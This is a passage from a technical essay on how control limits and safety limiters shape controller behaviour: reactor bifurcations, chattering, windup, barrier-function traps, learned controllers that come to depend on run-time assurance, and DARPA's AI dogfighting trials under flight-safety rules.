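100X = (T − Tc) + 0.478(T − 350)

where Tc is the coolant temperature. The left side is the heat of reaction. On the right are the heat that passes to the coolant and the heat that the flow carries away, which is negative when the tank is cooler than the feed.

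A steady state is a temperature at which the two sides are equal. As T rises, the left side follows an S-shaped curve, because the reaction is slow when cold, speeds up sharply, and then runs short of A. The right side is a straight line that shifts as the coolant warms. Suppose the controller's task is to raise conversion, and it starts with a cold tank and warms the coolant slowly. Solving the two equations gives the following steady states.

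| Coolant | Tank | Conversion | Stable without feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 K | 312.7 K | 4.8% | yes |
| 295 K | 317.7 K | 7.3% | yes |
| 300 K | 324.5 K | 12.3% | yes |
| 302 K | 328.7 K | 16.5% | yes |
| 303 K | 332.6 K | 21.3% | yes |
| 304 K | 376.7 K | 85.5% | no |

Suppose a restricted trial caps the coolant at 300 K. A straight line through the results at 290 K and 300 K predicts 15 percent conversion at 304 K. The shadow price at the cap, 1.5 percentage points per degree, predicts 18 percent, as does a curve fitted through the results at 290, 295 and 300 K. If v(L) were concave, 18 percent would be the most conversion possible at 304 K. The trial results weakly suggest that it isn't concave, since the gain from each extra degree grows as the coolant warms. But they don't show how large the change above the cap is or at what temperature it occurs.

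At about 303.2 K, the straight line no longer touches the lower part of the S-curve, so the cold steady state disappears and only the hot one remains, at around 85 percent. Mathematicians call this a *fold bifurcation*. *Active search for Bifurcations* (2024) studies one in a reactor model of this type. In that model, two very different stable ways of running begin to coexist at the fold.

### The hazard beyond the same limit

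With the coolant at 304 K, the reactor has a hot steady state but doesn't stay in it. Near that state, a small disturbance makes the temperature oscillate about once every two minutes, and each swing is nearly three times as large as the last. In a simulation that starts from the steady state for 300 K coolant and raises the coolant to 304 K, the tank warms slowly from 324 to 341 K over about three minutes. Then the unreacted A in the tank reacts almost at once, and the temperature peaks at about 470 K (nearly 200 °C) less than four minutes after the change. The tank cools, A builds up again, and the cycle repeats roughly every eight minutes.

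Conversion averages only about 45 percent over a cycle. That is still far above the supposed ceiling of 18 percent, but a controller can reach the full 85 percent only by continually adjusting the coolant to keep the hot state steady. A trial capped at 300 K would test a different strategy, because in the cold regime the reactor settles by itself and the controller can pick a coolant temperature and wait. In the hot regime, picking 304 K and waiting causes temperature spikes. Above roughly 306.2 K, the hot state becomes stable against small disturbances even without feedback, at about 88 percent conversion, so a somewhat wider limit makes this part of the task easier again.

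The starting point also matters. With the coolant at 300 K, the equations have two more steady states besides the cold one, at 350 K with 50 percent conversion and at 370 K with 79 percent. Both are unstable. LearnChemE's *Multiple Steady States in CSTR with Heat Exchange*, a teaching simulation, shows more generally that the start-up conditions determine which state such a reactor reaches. If the tank started hot, a capable controller could in principle hold it at about 76 percent conversion with the coolant near 299 K, without exceeding the cap. The 300 K cap therefore blocks the simplest route to the hot regime from a cold start, but does not quite rule that regime out.

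A limit meant as a precaution can also create a hazard. *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (Ball and Gray, 2012) re-examined a published model of a reactor for making nitroglycerine. The earlier analysis had looked only for steady states, where heat production and removal balance, and had not tested whether a disturbance would grow. At one of its operating points, the tank ran steadily at 281 K. Ball and Gray calculated that lowering the coolant below 257 K would set off temperature swings, and a simulation with coolant at 250 K reached peaks of about 295 K. They suspected an error in the published heat balance, so the exact temperatures deserve little weight. But since 1969, chemists have observed such oscillations in real reactors running other reactions. If operators forced a controller to use colder coolant as a precaution, they could cause the instability they wanted to avoid.

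Reinforcement-learning researchers already use this type of reactor to compare controllers. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) compares three learning algorithms on holding the concentration of A at targets between 0.85 and 0.90 moles per litre. Each algorithm sets the coolant temperature 60 times in 25 minutes, anywhere between 295 and 302 K. With the textbook parameters, those targets correspond to 10 to 15 percent conversion and need steady coolant temperatures between about 298.2 and 301.4 K, so they all lie in the cold regime. DDPG came closest to a reference controller that had a perfect model of the reactor. The comparison is fair for that task, but it gives no evidence about which algorithm could hold the reactor steady at 85 percent conversion.

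## What does a controller do at the edge of its envelope?

A pump capped at 4 cubic metres a minute, when its best flow is 6, will run at 4 all day. This is an example of *edge behaviour*, which is whatever a controller does because a limit restricts it. It is harmless in the pump's case, but controllers at a limit may also oscillate, overshoot or stop well short of their goal. Operators who see this during a restricted trial can easily blame the wrong component.

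### Resting on the limit

A controller stays at a limit when its results keep improving all the way up to that limit, as the pump's do. But the clipped batch controller also stays at its limit of 4 units of heat, even though 2 would earn more. Both logs show a flat line at the limit, although only the pump is at its best permitted setting.

Engineers can tell these cases apart without widening the envelope by moving the controller slightly inside the limit. Lowering the pump's flow from 4 to 3.5 cuts its earnings from 32 to 29.75 euros an hour. Lowering the heat from 4 units to 3 turns the loss of 5 into break-even, so the limiter was holding the plant at a bad setting. A controller that doesn't rest at a limit may still be restricted by it. The retrained batch controller, for example, settles well clear of the limit that rules out its best strategy.

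### Chattering

A controller has more trouble staying at a limit on a state, such as a temperature, than at a limit on a command, because it changes the state only indirectly. Suppose a tank may not exceed 85 °C, but the controller on its own would heat it to 90 and hold it there. The controller heats the tank by 2 degrees a minute. Whenever the reading is above 85, a backup takes over for the next minute and cools the tank by 3. Starting from 84, the readings run 86, 83, 85, 87, 84, and then repeat. The equipment switches between heating and cooling four times every five minutes, but the average is exactly 85, so a log of hourly averages would make the tank look steady at its limit.

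Control engineers call this *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe it as a controller repeatedly issuing commands that would cross a limit and a limiter continually stopping it, which makes the motion jerky and inefficient. They measure it by dividing the change in the control inputs between time steps by the length of the step, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares of these rates. On their simulated drone, a controller trained without the limiter scored 16.4 when it flew with one. Controllers trained with the limiter and a penalty for corrections scored between 9.4 and 3.0, and flew more smoothly as the penalty increased.

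On the real drone, though, the smoothest flights, at 143.8, came from a controller that had never trained with the limiter but had learned from penalties where the bounds were. The best tracker among the controllers trained with the limiter scored 199.9, and a controller with neither kind of training scored 237.3. As with the drone's scores, most of the benefit seems to come from learning where the bounds are.

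The limiter can also contribute to the chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that all their controllers chattered less when the limiter took the controller's next two actions into account instead of only one.

Oh and colleagues likewise attribute chattering to policies that are unaware of the limiter. Their theorem implies that a learner that adapts to the limiter would learn to avoid any chattering that lowers its reward. But if the reward leaves out valve wear, the theorem gives no reason to expect the chattering to stop.

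### Integrator windup

Many conventional controllers contain an *integrator*, which adds up past errors so that a small but persistent error eventually produces a strong response. This works badly at a limit, because the limit prevents the correction and the integrator keeps adding up the remaining error.

For example, suppose the pump has a target flow of 6 and a cap of 4. Each minute, the controller adds half the gap between the target and the measured flow to its previous command. The cap holds the flow at 4, so the gap stays at 2 and the command rises by 1 a minute. At minute 10, the engineers remove the cap. The last column shows the same pump with a standard correction called *anti-windup*. Before each update, the corrected controller replaces its stored command with the flow the pump actually delivered.

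| Minute | Command | Flow | Flow with anti-windup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 (cap removed) | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 5.75 |
| 13 | 7 | 7 | 5.88 |

At a flow of 14 the pump loses 28 euros an hour, whereas it earned 32 under the cap. This surge came from error that the controller accumulated over ten minutes. The longer a trial holds such a controller against a limit, the worse the surge when the limit is lifted. Operators who saw the surge might well decide that the wider limit was dangerous and put the cap back, even though a flow of 6 is good.

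Windup can distort a trial even if nobody changes the limit. If the limit stays at 4 and the target drops to 3 at minute 10, the command falls from 14 at half a unit a minute. It takes twenty minutes to reach 4, and the pump keeps running at 4 until then.

A learned policy that uses only current sensor readings has no accumulated error to release. However, a neural network with memory may develop something similar, and learned controllers often run on top of conventional loops with integrators. On Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' real drone, for example, the learned policy chose the roll and pitch angles, and an onboard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller tracked them. Engineers who find no problem in the learned policy should still check for accumulated error in the loops below it.

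### Getting stuck

A plant can come to rest at a limit even when its goal lies inside the envelope. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) proves that a common kind of limiter can cause this.

The limiter relies on a *control barrier function* h, a number calculated from the plant's state. It is positive inside the permitted region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The limiter requires

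dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The plant may therefore approach the boundary, but only ever more slowly, and it can't cross. A second function V, the *control Lyapunov function*, measures how far the plant is from its goal and is zero only there. To make progress, the controller has to bring V down at a certain minimum rate. At every instant, an optimisation picks the smallest control action that satisfies both conditions. If they conflict, it relaxes the progress condition and keeps the safety condition.

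Reis and colleagues' example is a robot on a flat surface that moves in whatever direction it is told. Its goal is the point (0, 0), and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). The distance measure is

V = ½(6x² + y²)

Suppose the robot comes down and reaches the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5). The quickest way to reduce V is to go straight down, but the barrier blocks that direction. Neither condition pushes the robot sideways, so it stops.

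If the robot is nudged, it slides back to the top of the obstacle. V weights sideways errors six times as heavily as vertical ones, so on the way round the obstacle it would rise from about 10.1 to about 12.2 before falling. Mathematicians call such a resting point *asymptotically stable* because it draws in everything that starts near enough. In the simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, never reached its goal.

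Whether the trap holds depends on how the curvature of V compares with that of the obstacle. In this layout, calculating V along the obstacle's edge shows that the resting point is stable if V weights sideways errors more than three times as heavily as vertical ones. With equal weights, the robot still stops if it arrives from directly above, but the slightest disturbance sends it around the obstacle.

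Reis and colleagues propose rotating V about the goal as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the direction of progress never lines up with the direction the barrier blocks. With this change, every robot in their simulations reached the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) object in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that the rotation adds another condition to the optimisation, and that Reis and colleagues only assume that a solution always exists.

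Tan and Dimarogonas also examine robots that stop in open space, away from any boundary. They stop because the optimisation penalises large control actions and may relax the progress condition to keep them small. In one example, the robot drifts away from the goal at a speed equal to its distance from the goal. The optimisation brings it to rest within √(2/p) of the goal, where p is the penalty for relaxing the progress condition. A penalty of 2 can leave the robot 1 unit away, and a penalty of 200 can leave it 0.1 units away.

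The proposed remedy starts from a controller that is known to reach the goal when nothing is in the way. The optimisation then chooses the smallest correction to that controller, instead of the smallest control action. If no correction is needed, the robot heads for the goal, whereas previously the smallest action was to do nothing. Under mild technical conditions, this provably eliminates all unwanted stops in open space, and every robot that starts close enough to the goal converges to it. It also eliminates one type of stop on the boundary, at points where the control action has no immediate effect on h.

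The trap on top of the obstacle is of a different type and remains. In Tan and Dimarogonas' example, the obstacle has radius 2 and is centred at (0, 4), and a robot can still get stuck at (0, 6). All but one of the simulated robots reached the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas also point out that no smooth controller could bring a robot to the goal from every starting point in this layout. Some robots have to pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and between their starting points there is one from which a robot passes on neither side.

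An industrial plant faces this kind of obstacle if its limits forbid some combination of, say, temperature and flow that lies between its present state and a better one. Operators would see the controller stay at a limit, as the pump does, and might conclude that its best setting lay beyond that limit. They can test this by starting the plant from a different permitted state. If it then settles somewhere better without crossing any limit, the controller was stuck the first time, even though the limits allowed a better state.

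### Learning to depend on the limiter

A controller that trains with a limiter may come to depend on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 learned controllers on three simulated tasks, using several kinds of limiter and two learning algorithms. They repeated every set-up with ten random seeds because learning depends partly on chance, and tested each controller after training, 100 times with the limiter and 100 times without it.

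In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres a second. The limiter caps the craft's speed at about 0.4 metres a second at 100 metres and lowers the cap as it gets closer. In the third task, the controller balances a pendulum upright, and the limiter keeps the pendulum within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical.

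The results below are for the learning algorithm PPO and a limiter called an *implicit simplex*. This limiter simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over after the proposed action. If taking over then would be too late, the limiter hands control to the backup before the action is taken. In half of the set-ups, the learner received a small penalty for each intervention.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with limiter | Success without limiter |
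|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In two-dimensional docking without a penalty, the limiter braked for the controller during training, so the controller received its reward whether or not it had learned to brake. The penalty eliminated dependence on the limiter in three dimensions but only reduced it in two. Not every controller in the affected groups became dependent, which Hamilton and colleagues attributed to the random seed.

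A good controller keeps the pendulum nearly upright, far from the limit, which explains the pendulum results. The limiter never acted in the final tests, except with controllers whose training data recorded the limiter's actions as if the controller had chosen them. With those controllers, it intervened about 28 times per run. They kept the pendulum within bounds for all 200 time steps with the limiter, but for only 65 on average without it.

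Dependence was less common with the other algorithm, SAC. But SAC's controllers hardly ever docked, with or without a limiter, so they had little docking success to lose.

A controller can also depend on a limiter without its success rate showing it. A different limiter, the *explicit simplex*, checks the state against a safe set worked out in advance. In two-dimensional docking, controllers that had not been penalised for interventions succeeded 85 percent of the time with this limiter and 83 percent without it, but without it they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Controllers that had been penalised succeeded slightly more often and broke the limits about once in 700 steps.

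The simulated drone controller whose score collapsed without its limiter had trained with a penalty weight of 1. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a weight of 0.1 instead, removing the limiter cut the score even further, from 213 to 11. With a weight of 10, the average was 211 both with and without the limiter, though the scores without it varied widely (a standard deviation of 50). A weight of 100 brought both scores down to 202. Every controller they tested crossed the bounds at times without the limiter.

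Training with the limiter also had benefits. Only 0.2 percent of training steps broke a constraint, compared with 83 percent in ordinary training. The drone also needed 2.5 times fewer interactions with its environment to pass a score of 200, though each step took about five times as long to compute.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learn With Imagination* that the size of a correction is a poor guide to danger, because a slight change of steering may be all that prevents a crash while a large one may make little difference. They instead use a simulator to calculate how much more dangerous the next state would have been if the proposed action had gone ahead, and train the controller to reduce this "imaginary cost" to zero. They tested their simulated robots without the limiter after each round of training, and violations fell to nearly zero. On the one task where they compared the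 two measures, the imaginary cost worked better than the size of the correction. The method assumes that the simulator matches the robot exactly, but no plant model is exact.

A controller that depends on its limiter can be part of a good system if the limiter is permanent, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it. But engineers run a restricted trial because they may later widen the limits, and a dependent controller can pass that trial and then fail once the limits are widened.

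### Separating the limiter's effects from the controller's

The docking success rate of 0.92 measures the controller and limiter together. To find out how much each contributes, engineers can freeze the controller in simulation and run it from the same starting states with the limiter on and off. On the simulated drone, the limiter lowered the score of a controller that had trained without it. Another controller, trained with the limiter and a light penalty, scored well, but much of its score was due to the limiter.

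Even so, a drop in performance after removing the limiter doesn't prove that the controller learned to depend on it. To show that, engineers also need to test a controller trained without one. Hamilton and colleagues made this comparison for the explicit simplex in two-dimensional docking. Controllers trained without the limiter succeeded 60 percent of the time with it and 47 percent without it, so it helped them even though they couldn't have learned to rely on it. Controllers trained with the limiter, and without penalties, succeeded 85 percent of the time with it and 83 percent without it. Most of the improvement in docking therefore came from training with the limiter and remained after it was removed, although the controllers also kept speeding.

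The comparison also has to be fair in other ways. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning, they found that some had given the ordinary learners harder starting positions, made them learn to recover from crashes, or tuned only the new method's settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

If the limiter never acts during a run, it can't have caused anything that happened in that run. Sun and colleagues prove that, for plants without randomness, if a run with the limiter involves no corrections, the same controller starting from the same state will behave identically without it. They warn that the two runs may diverge after even one correction. A fault in a run without corrections therefore comes from the controller, although the controller may have learned the faulty behavior while training with a limiter.

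When the limiter acts, changing its design helps to locate a fault. If chattering decreases when the limiter looks further ahead, as it did on the drone, the limiter was contributing to it. Engineers can also pair the limiter with a deliberately poor controller. The pendulum limiter kept even the badly trained controllers within bounds for all 200 steps, so keeping the pendulum up that long with the limiter on is not evidence of a controller's skill.

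Engineers usually can't switch off the limiter on a live plant, so these comparisons depend on a simulator. They can first check that the simulator, with the limiter on, reproduces the live trial, including any chattering or sticking. But this only tests the simulator in states the limiter allowed. A model fitted to the chemical reactor's cold regime could pass this check and still fail to predict the jump in temperature when the coolant goes above 303 K.

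## What happened when AI dogfighting tactics met flight-safety rules?

Most of the controllers described so far had limits from the start. In one American military programme, however, AI agents first fought simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft whose pilots can see each other) with few safety rules. Later agents flew a real fighter jet under much stricter rules. The near-collision gun attacks that won in the simulator do not appear in the public accounts of the live flights.

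### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. Eight teams reached the finals in August 2020. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Lockheed Martin in the last round by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won 5–0 against a human pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

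DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive, highly accurate forward gun attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. In training contests, Air Force and Navy pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face each other directly. The distance prevents accidents and keeps a pilot from flying into the debris of an aircraft he has just shot down. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the attack, but he never fired a shot.

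The simulator's scoring favoured this tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, explain the rules. There were no bullets. An agent did damage whenever it kept its nose pointed within 1 degree of an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

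(3000 − d)/2500

A fight ended after 300 seconds or when one aircraft ran out of health, either from gun damage or from flying below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues do not list collisions among the ways a fight could end.

If two aircraft approach head-on at a constant speed, each foot takes the same time to cover. An attacker that holds its aim from 3,000 feet down to d feet has done the fraction ((3000 − d)/2500)² of the damage possible in the whole pass. The last column below gives the sideways error that 1 degree allows.

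| Distance | Damage per second | Share of the pass's damage done so far | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ft | 0 | 0% | 52 ft |
| 2,000 ft | 0.40 | 16% | 35 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 0.80 | 64% | 17 ft |
| 800 ft | 0.88 | 77% | 14 ft |
| 500 ft | 1.00 | 100% | 9 ft |

Lockheed's agent tended to break off its attack at about 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's kept attacking. Lockheed's agent scored 7 percent more shots in the final, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It was usually shot down in the first head-on exchange, though Heron's agent often had little health left afterward. When Lockheed's agent survived that exchange, it generally gained the better position and kept it.

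Pope and colleagues suspect they trained their agent to be too patient. During part of its training they gave both aircraft ten times the normal health, which made a good position worth more than immediate damage. The 16–4 score doesn't isolate the value of the last few hundred feet, because the agents differed in other ways. A Heron engineer said in a live YouTube Q&A that his agent steered smoothly, at about 10 commands a second where most rivals seemed to use 50, and that this helped it hold its aim (Aviation Today, 2020).

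### What the 500-foot rule would have changed

The rule would limit Heron's agent even though the gun stopped scoring at 500 feet. To miss its opponent by 500 feet, an aircraft on a collision course has to stop aiming and turn away before it gets that close.

Suppose two aircraft fly directly at each other at 600 miles an hour each and can start a turn instantly. They close at 1,760 feet a second and cross the entire scoring zone in 1.4 seconds. If only one turns away, at the F-16's limit of 9 g, it has to start more than 3,000 feet out to keep the required passing distance, which is before the gun can score. If both turn away in opposite directions, they can wait until about 2,300 feet, by which point the attacker has done less than a tenth of the available damage. A rule about passing distance would therefore remove nearly all of the attack, even without the separate ban on facing off.

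The 500-foot rule guards against physical danger, with a margin for error. Two jets can pass 100 feet apart unharmed if neither makes a mistake. In a real war, pilots would not be bound by the training rule, but they would still risk collision and debris. A trial under the rule therefore excludes an attack that combat might allow. The 2020 scoring, by contrast, seems to have let agents make that attack without facing its main risks.

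### The flights on the X-62A

DARPA next moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. DARPA found no major problems, but the flights differed in some ways from the simulations.

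*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes a joint Air Force and MIT team that joined the programme in 2022 and had another agent flying the aircraft within six months. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works was one of the programme's industry partners, but DARPA does not name it among the developers whose agents flew in December 2022.

These agents had to follow safety rules that the 2020 agents did not. Defense News reports that the earlier agents had no training in safety guidelines, including the ones that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations at first had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the programme added them before live flight. Johns Hopkins APL also put training rules and safety protocols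 into the software that connects the agents to the aircraft. The programme appears to have retrained its agents under limits, like the batch controller that learned to command 2 units of heat. It may also have used a limiter, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether APL's software could change an agent's commands or only monitored them.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. The AI agents began with defensive flying and moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. The closest distance was 2,000 feet, according to the Air Force release *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes Colonel James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, as saying that no training rules were violated. Officials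 would not give the win–loss record, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

Reports often mention 21 flights but differ on whether that number includes the dogfights. DefenseScoop (2024) cites a Defense Department update that counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* divides them among three test windows. Defense News dates the live tests to December 2022, April 2023 and September 2023, so the third window was probably the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, counts 21 missions before the dogfights began. The department's update makes it more likely that the 21 flights include the dogfights. Either way, 21 is the number of flights, and the reports don't say how many dogfights took place. Each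 flight in December 2022 included numerous test points, so one flight in September 2023 may have included several dogfights.

### What the live flights are evidence for

The flights are good evidence that learned agents can fly a real fighter aggressively near another aircraft while following safety rules, but there were few of them. If one unchanged agent had made 21 independent flights without a takeover, its true takeover rate could still be as high as 13 percent per flight (at 95 percent confidence). But the programme tested several agents and reprogrammed them almost daily, so any one version made far fewer than 21 flights. The evidence also comes from the programme's own officials.

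The flights provide almost no evidence about the tactic that won in 2020, because at a closest distance of 2,000 feet, an agent could have done at most 16 percent of the damage that the 2020 scoring allowed in a full head-on pass. Publishing the win–loss record would not provide that evidence, since a loss might have happened because the rules took away the agents' best attack, and a win would have come from some other tactic. The agents, the aircraft and the human opponent had also changed since 2020, so nobody could attribute the difference between the two results to the rules alone.

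The programme, whose stated aim was trust, had good reasons not to test the tactic. Defense One (2024) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told reporters its purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. He said that asking who won missed much of what the flights had tested. DARPA was also measuring whether pilots trusted an AI to fly the dogfight while they managed the wider battle from the cockpit, and pilots are unlikely to trust an agent that regularly takes them within 100 feet of another jet.

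It is also unclear whether the rules removed anything valuable. The 2020 agents knew their opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. Justin Mock, an Air Force pilot who commented on the finals, called Heron's aim "superhuman" but warned that nobody has perfect information in a real fight. DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

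This matters most at close range, where the allowed error is smallest. If an agent's estimate of its opponent's position were 30 feet off to one side, it would still be aiming within 1 degree at 3,000 feet. Inside about 1,700 feet, it would miss and lose nearly three quarters of the damage it could have done on that pass.

Even if the aim held up, the tactic might not be worth the risk to the aircraft. In the simulator, an agent that destroyed its opponent and survived with almost no health left had won. A real jet that badly damaged might not get home. Such a loss might still be acceptable for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, and the Center for Public Integrity quotes the defence analyst Peter Singer on using AI-flown aircraft as sacrificial decoys to protect human pilots. But how good the trade is depends on what each aircraft costs, which the 2020 scoring left out.

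However, the lack of perfect information does not explain why the tactic was missing from the live flights. Hefron told The War Zone that the plan had always been to send each aircraft's state over a data link. Search confirms that the agent on the X-62A received the data it needed from its adversary instead of finding it with sensors. The live agents therefore kept much of the 2020 agents' information advantage, apart from any errors or delays in the link. The safety rules would have excluded a pass at 100 feet even with perfect data.

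The 2020 result also encouraged some people to claim too much. In the slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021), the programme's manager at the time, cites the 5–0 win as proof that AI outperforms humans "in aspects of air combat". That is fair for aiming with perfect information. But on the same slide, Javorsek calls it "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. The trials did not test that, and Heron's agent won with a tactic that the later agents were not allowed to use.

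Lockheed's result gives the broader claim some support. Its agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, although it usually broke off head-on attacks earlier than Heron's. It took shots from the front and the side and exploited the pilot's mistakes. So an agent could beat an expert in that simulator without pressing every attack to the last moment. Pope and colleagues suggest using their agent when self-preservation matters most and nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. No public result shows how the agent would have done against the same pilot with a 500-foot rule and real sensors.

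### Flights since 2023

The combat tests continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). That May, the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the X-62A with an AI at the controls. Later work has focused on limits and sensors.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a limiter on the X-62A. Like the implicit simplex in the spacecraft-docking tests, it predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, took over. It blends in more of that manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit, up to a complete takeover, whereas the implicit simplex switches all at once. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on g-forces, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues argue that aircraft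 need limiters like this because abrupt, conservative takeovers can prevent a flight from achieving its goals. A limiter that steps in later and more gently could leave an AI agent more of its own strategy, but these tests used a human pilot and did not include a minimum distance from another aircraft.

More recently, an AI-flown X-62A has intercepted crewed jets. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the Air Force has also begun integrating a new radar into the X-62A. If future agents have to track their opponents by radar, engineers could measure how much the 2020 agents' accuracy depended on perfect information. They could begin at distances the safety rules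 already allow.

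## What can a restricted trial show about full authority?

The X-62A flights could not show how the winning tactic of 2020 would have fared, because no agent used it. People who run restricted trials still want to know what to expect from wider limits. After a good trial, their reasoning often goes like this:

1. The controller did well inside the envelope.
2. Full authority only adds options, since it permits everything the trial permitted.
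3. A controller with more options can always fall back on the old ones.
4. Therefore the controller will do at least as well with full authority.

After a poor trial, the opposite argument is that the controller would do no better with full authority, because wider limits would only give it more room to repeat its poor performance.

Two imaginary versions of the batch plant show how both arguments can fail. The two plants behave identically up to 4 units of heat. In plant A, 8 units drive off the impurity and the batch earns 60, as before. In plant B, 8 units scorch the product, so nobody buys it and the plant loses the 40 it spent on heat. The controller has learned from a simulator that 8 units earn 60.

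A trial capped at 4 units gives the same results in both plants, however long it runs. The controller earns 5 per batch with masking, which looks like a modest success, and loses 5 per batch with clipping, which looks like a failure. With full authority, it earns 60 per batch in plant A and loses 40 per batch in plant B, regardless of the trial's result.

### Why more options can make a controller worse

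The controller and the limiter produced the good result together, so the result doesn't show that the controller did well on its own. Full authority gives the controller more options, but it also takes away the limiter's help. For example, the docking controllers that had come to depend on their limiter for braking failed far more often without it.

Widening the limits never lowers the *best attainable* value, which makes the claim about falling back on old options the most persuasive. But a controller chooses the option it predicts will be best. In plant B it could still choose 2 units, but it chooses 8 because it predicts a profit of 60. An optimiser with more options is sure to do no worse only if its predictions are right for the new options and its objective still measures what the owner wants there. If 8 units of heat also wore out the vessel, and the objective left out wear, the recorded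 profit could rise while the owner lost money.

This can go wrong even if the predictions are unbiased. Suppose a controller has learned from the trial that one setting earns 5, and full authority adds ten settings that each earn 0. Its predictions for those ten are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten predictions averages about 15 and exceeds 5 more than 97 percent of the time. When it does, the controller swaps a setting that earns 5 for one that earns nothing, while predicting a gain. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

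A student project at Stanford, Chien (2026), *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient GPU Data-Center Cooling*, shows how hard it is to rule this out. Chien trained a simulator on cooling records from Marconi100, a 980-node supercomputer whose old controller had kept the pumps at nearly full speed. At each step, a planner tried 512 random sequences of actions in the simulator and carried out the best one. It ran the pumps at 51 to 67 percent of full speed and saved about 8 percent of cooling energy in the simulator. A more cautious learner, trained to penalize actions missing from the records, stayed close to the old controller and saved 0.3 percent, too little to distinguish from zero.

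Chien argues that the simulator is faithful because its scores for the recorded actions nearly matched those from the real data. But that check covers pumps running near full speed, and the saving depends on what happens at 51 to 67 percent. The saving may well be real, since slower pumps use much less power, but the records can't show whether slower pumps would also keep the computers cool.

The pessimistic argument fails because a controller with more authority may use a different strategy. In plant A, moving from 4 units to 8 replaces a cheap product with an expensive one, so the loss of 5 in the clipped trial does not predict the result at 8 units.

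### Data cover only the actions that somebody took

Statisticians describe this difficulty in terms of *support*, or *overlap*. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the formal condition. Let μ be the policy that collected the data and π the policy that somebody wants to evaluate. The data have full support for π if, in every situation x and for every action a,

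π(a|x) > 0 implies μ(a|x) > 0

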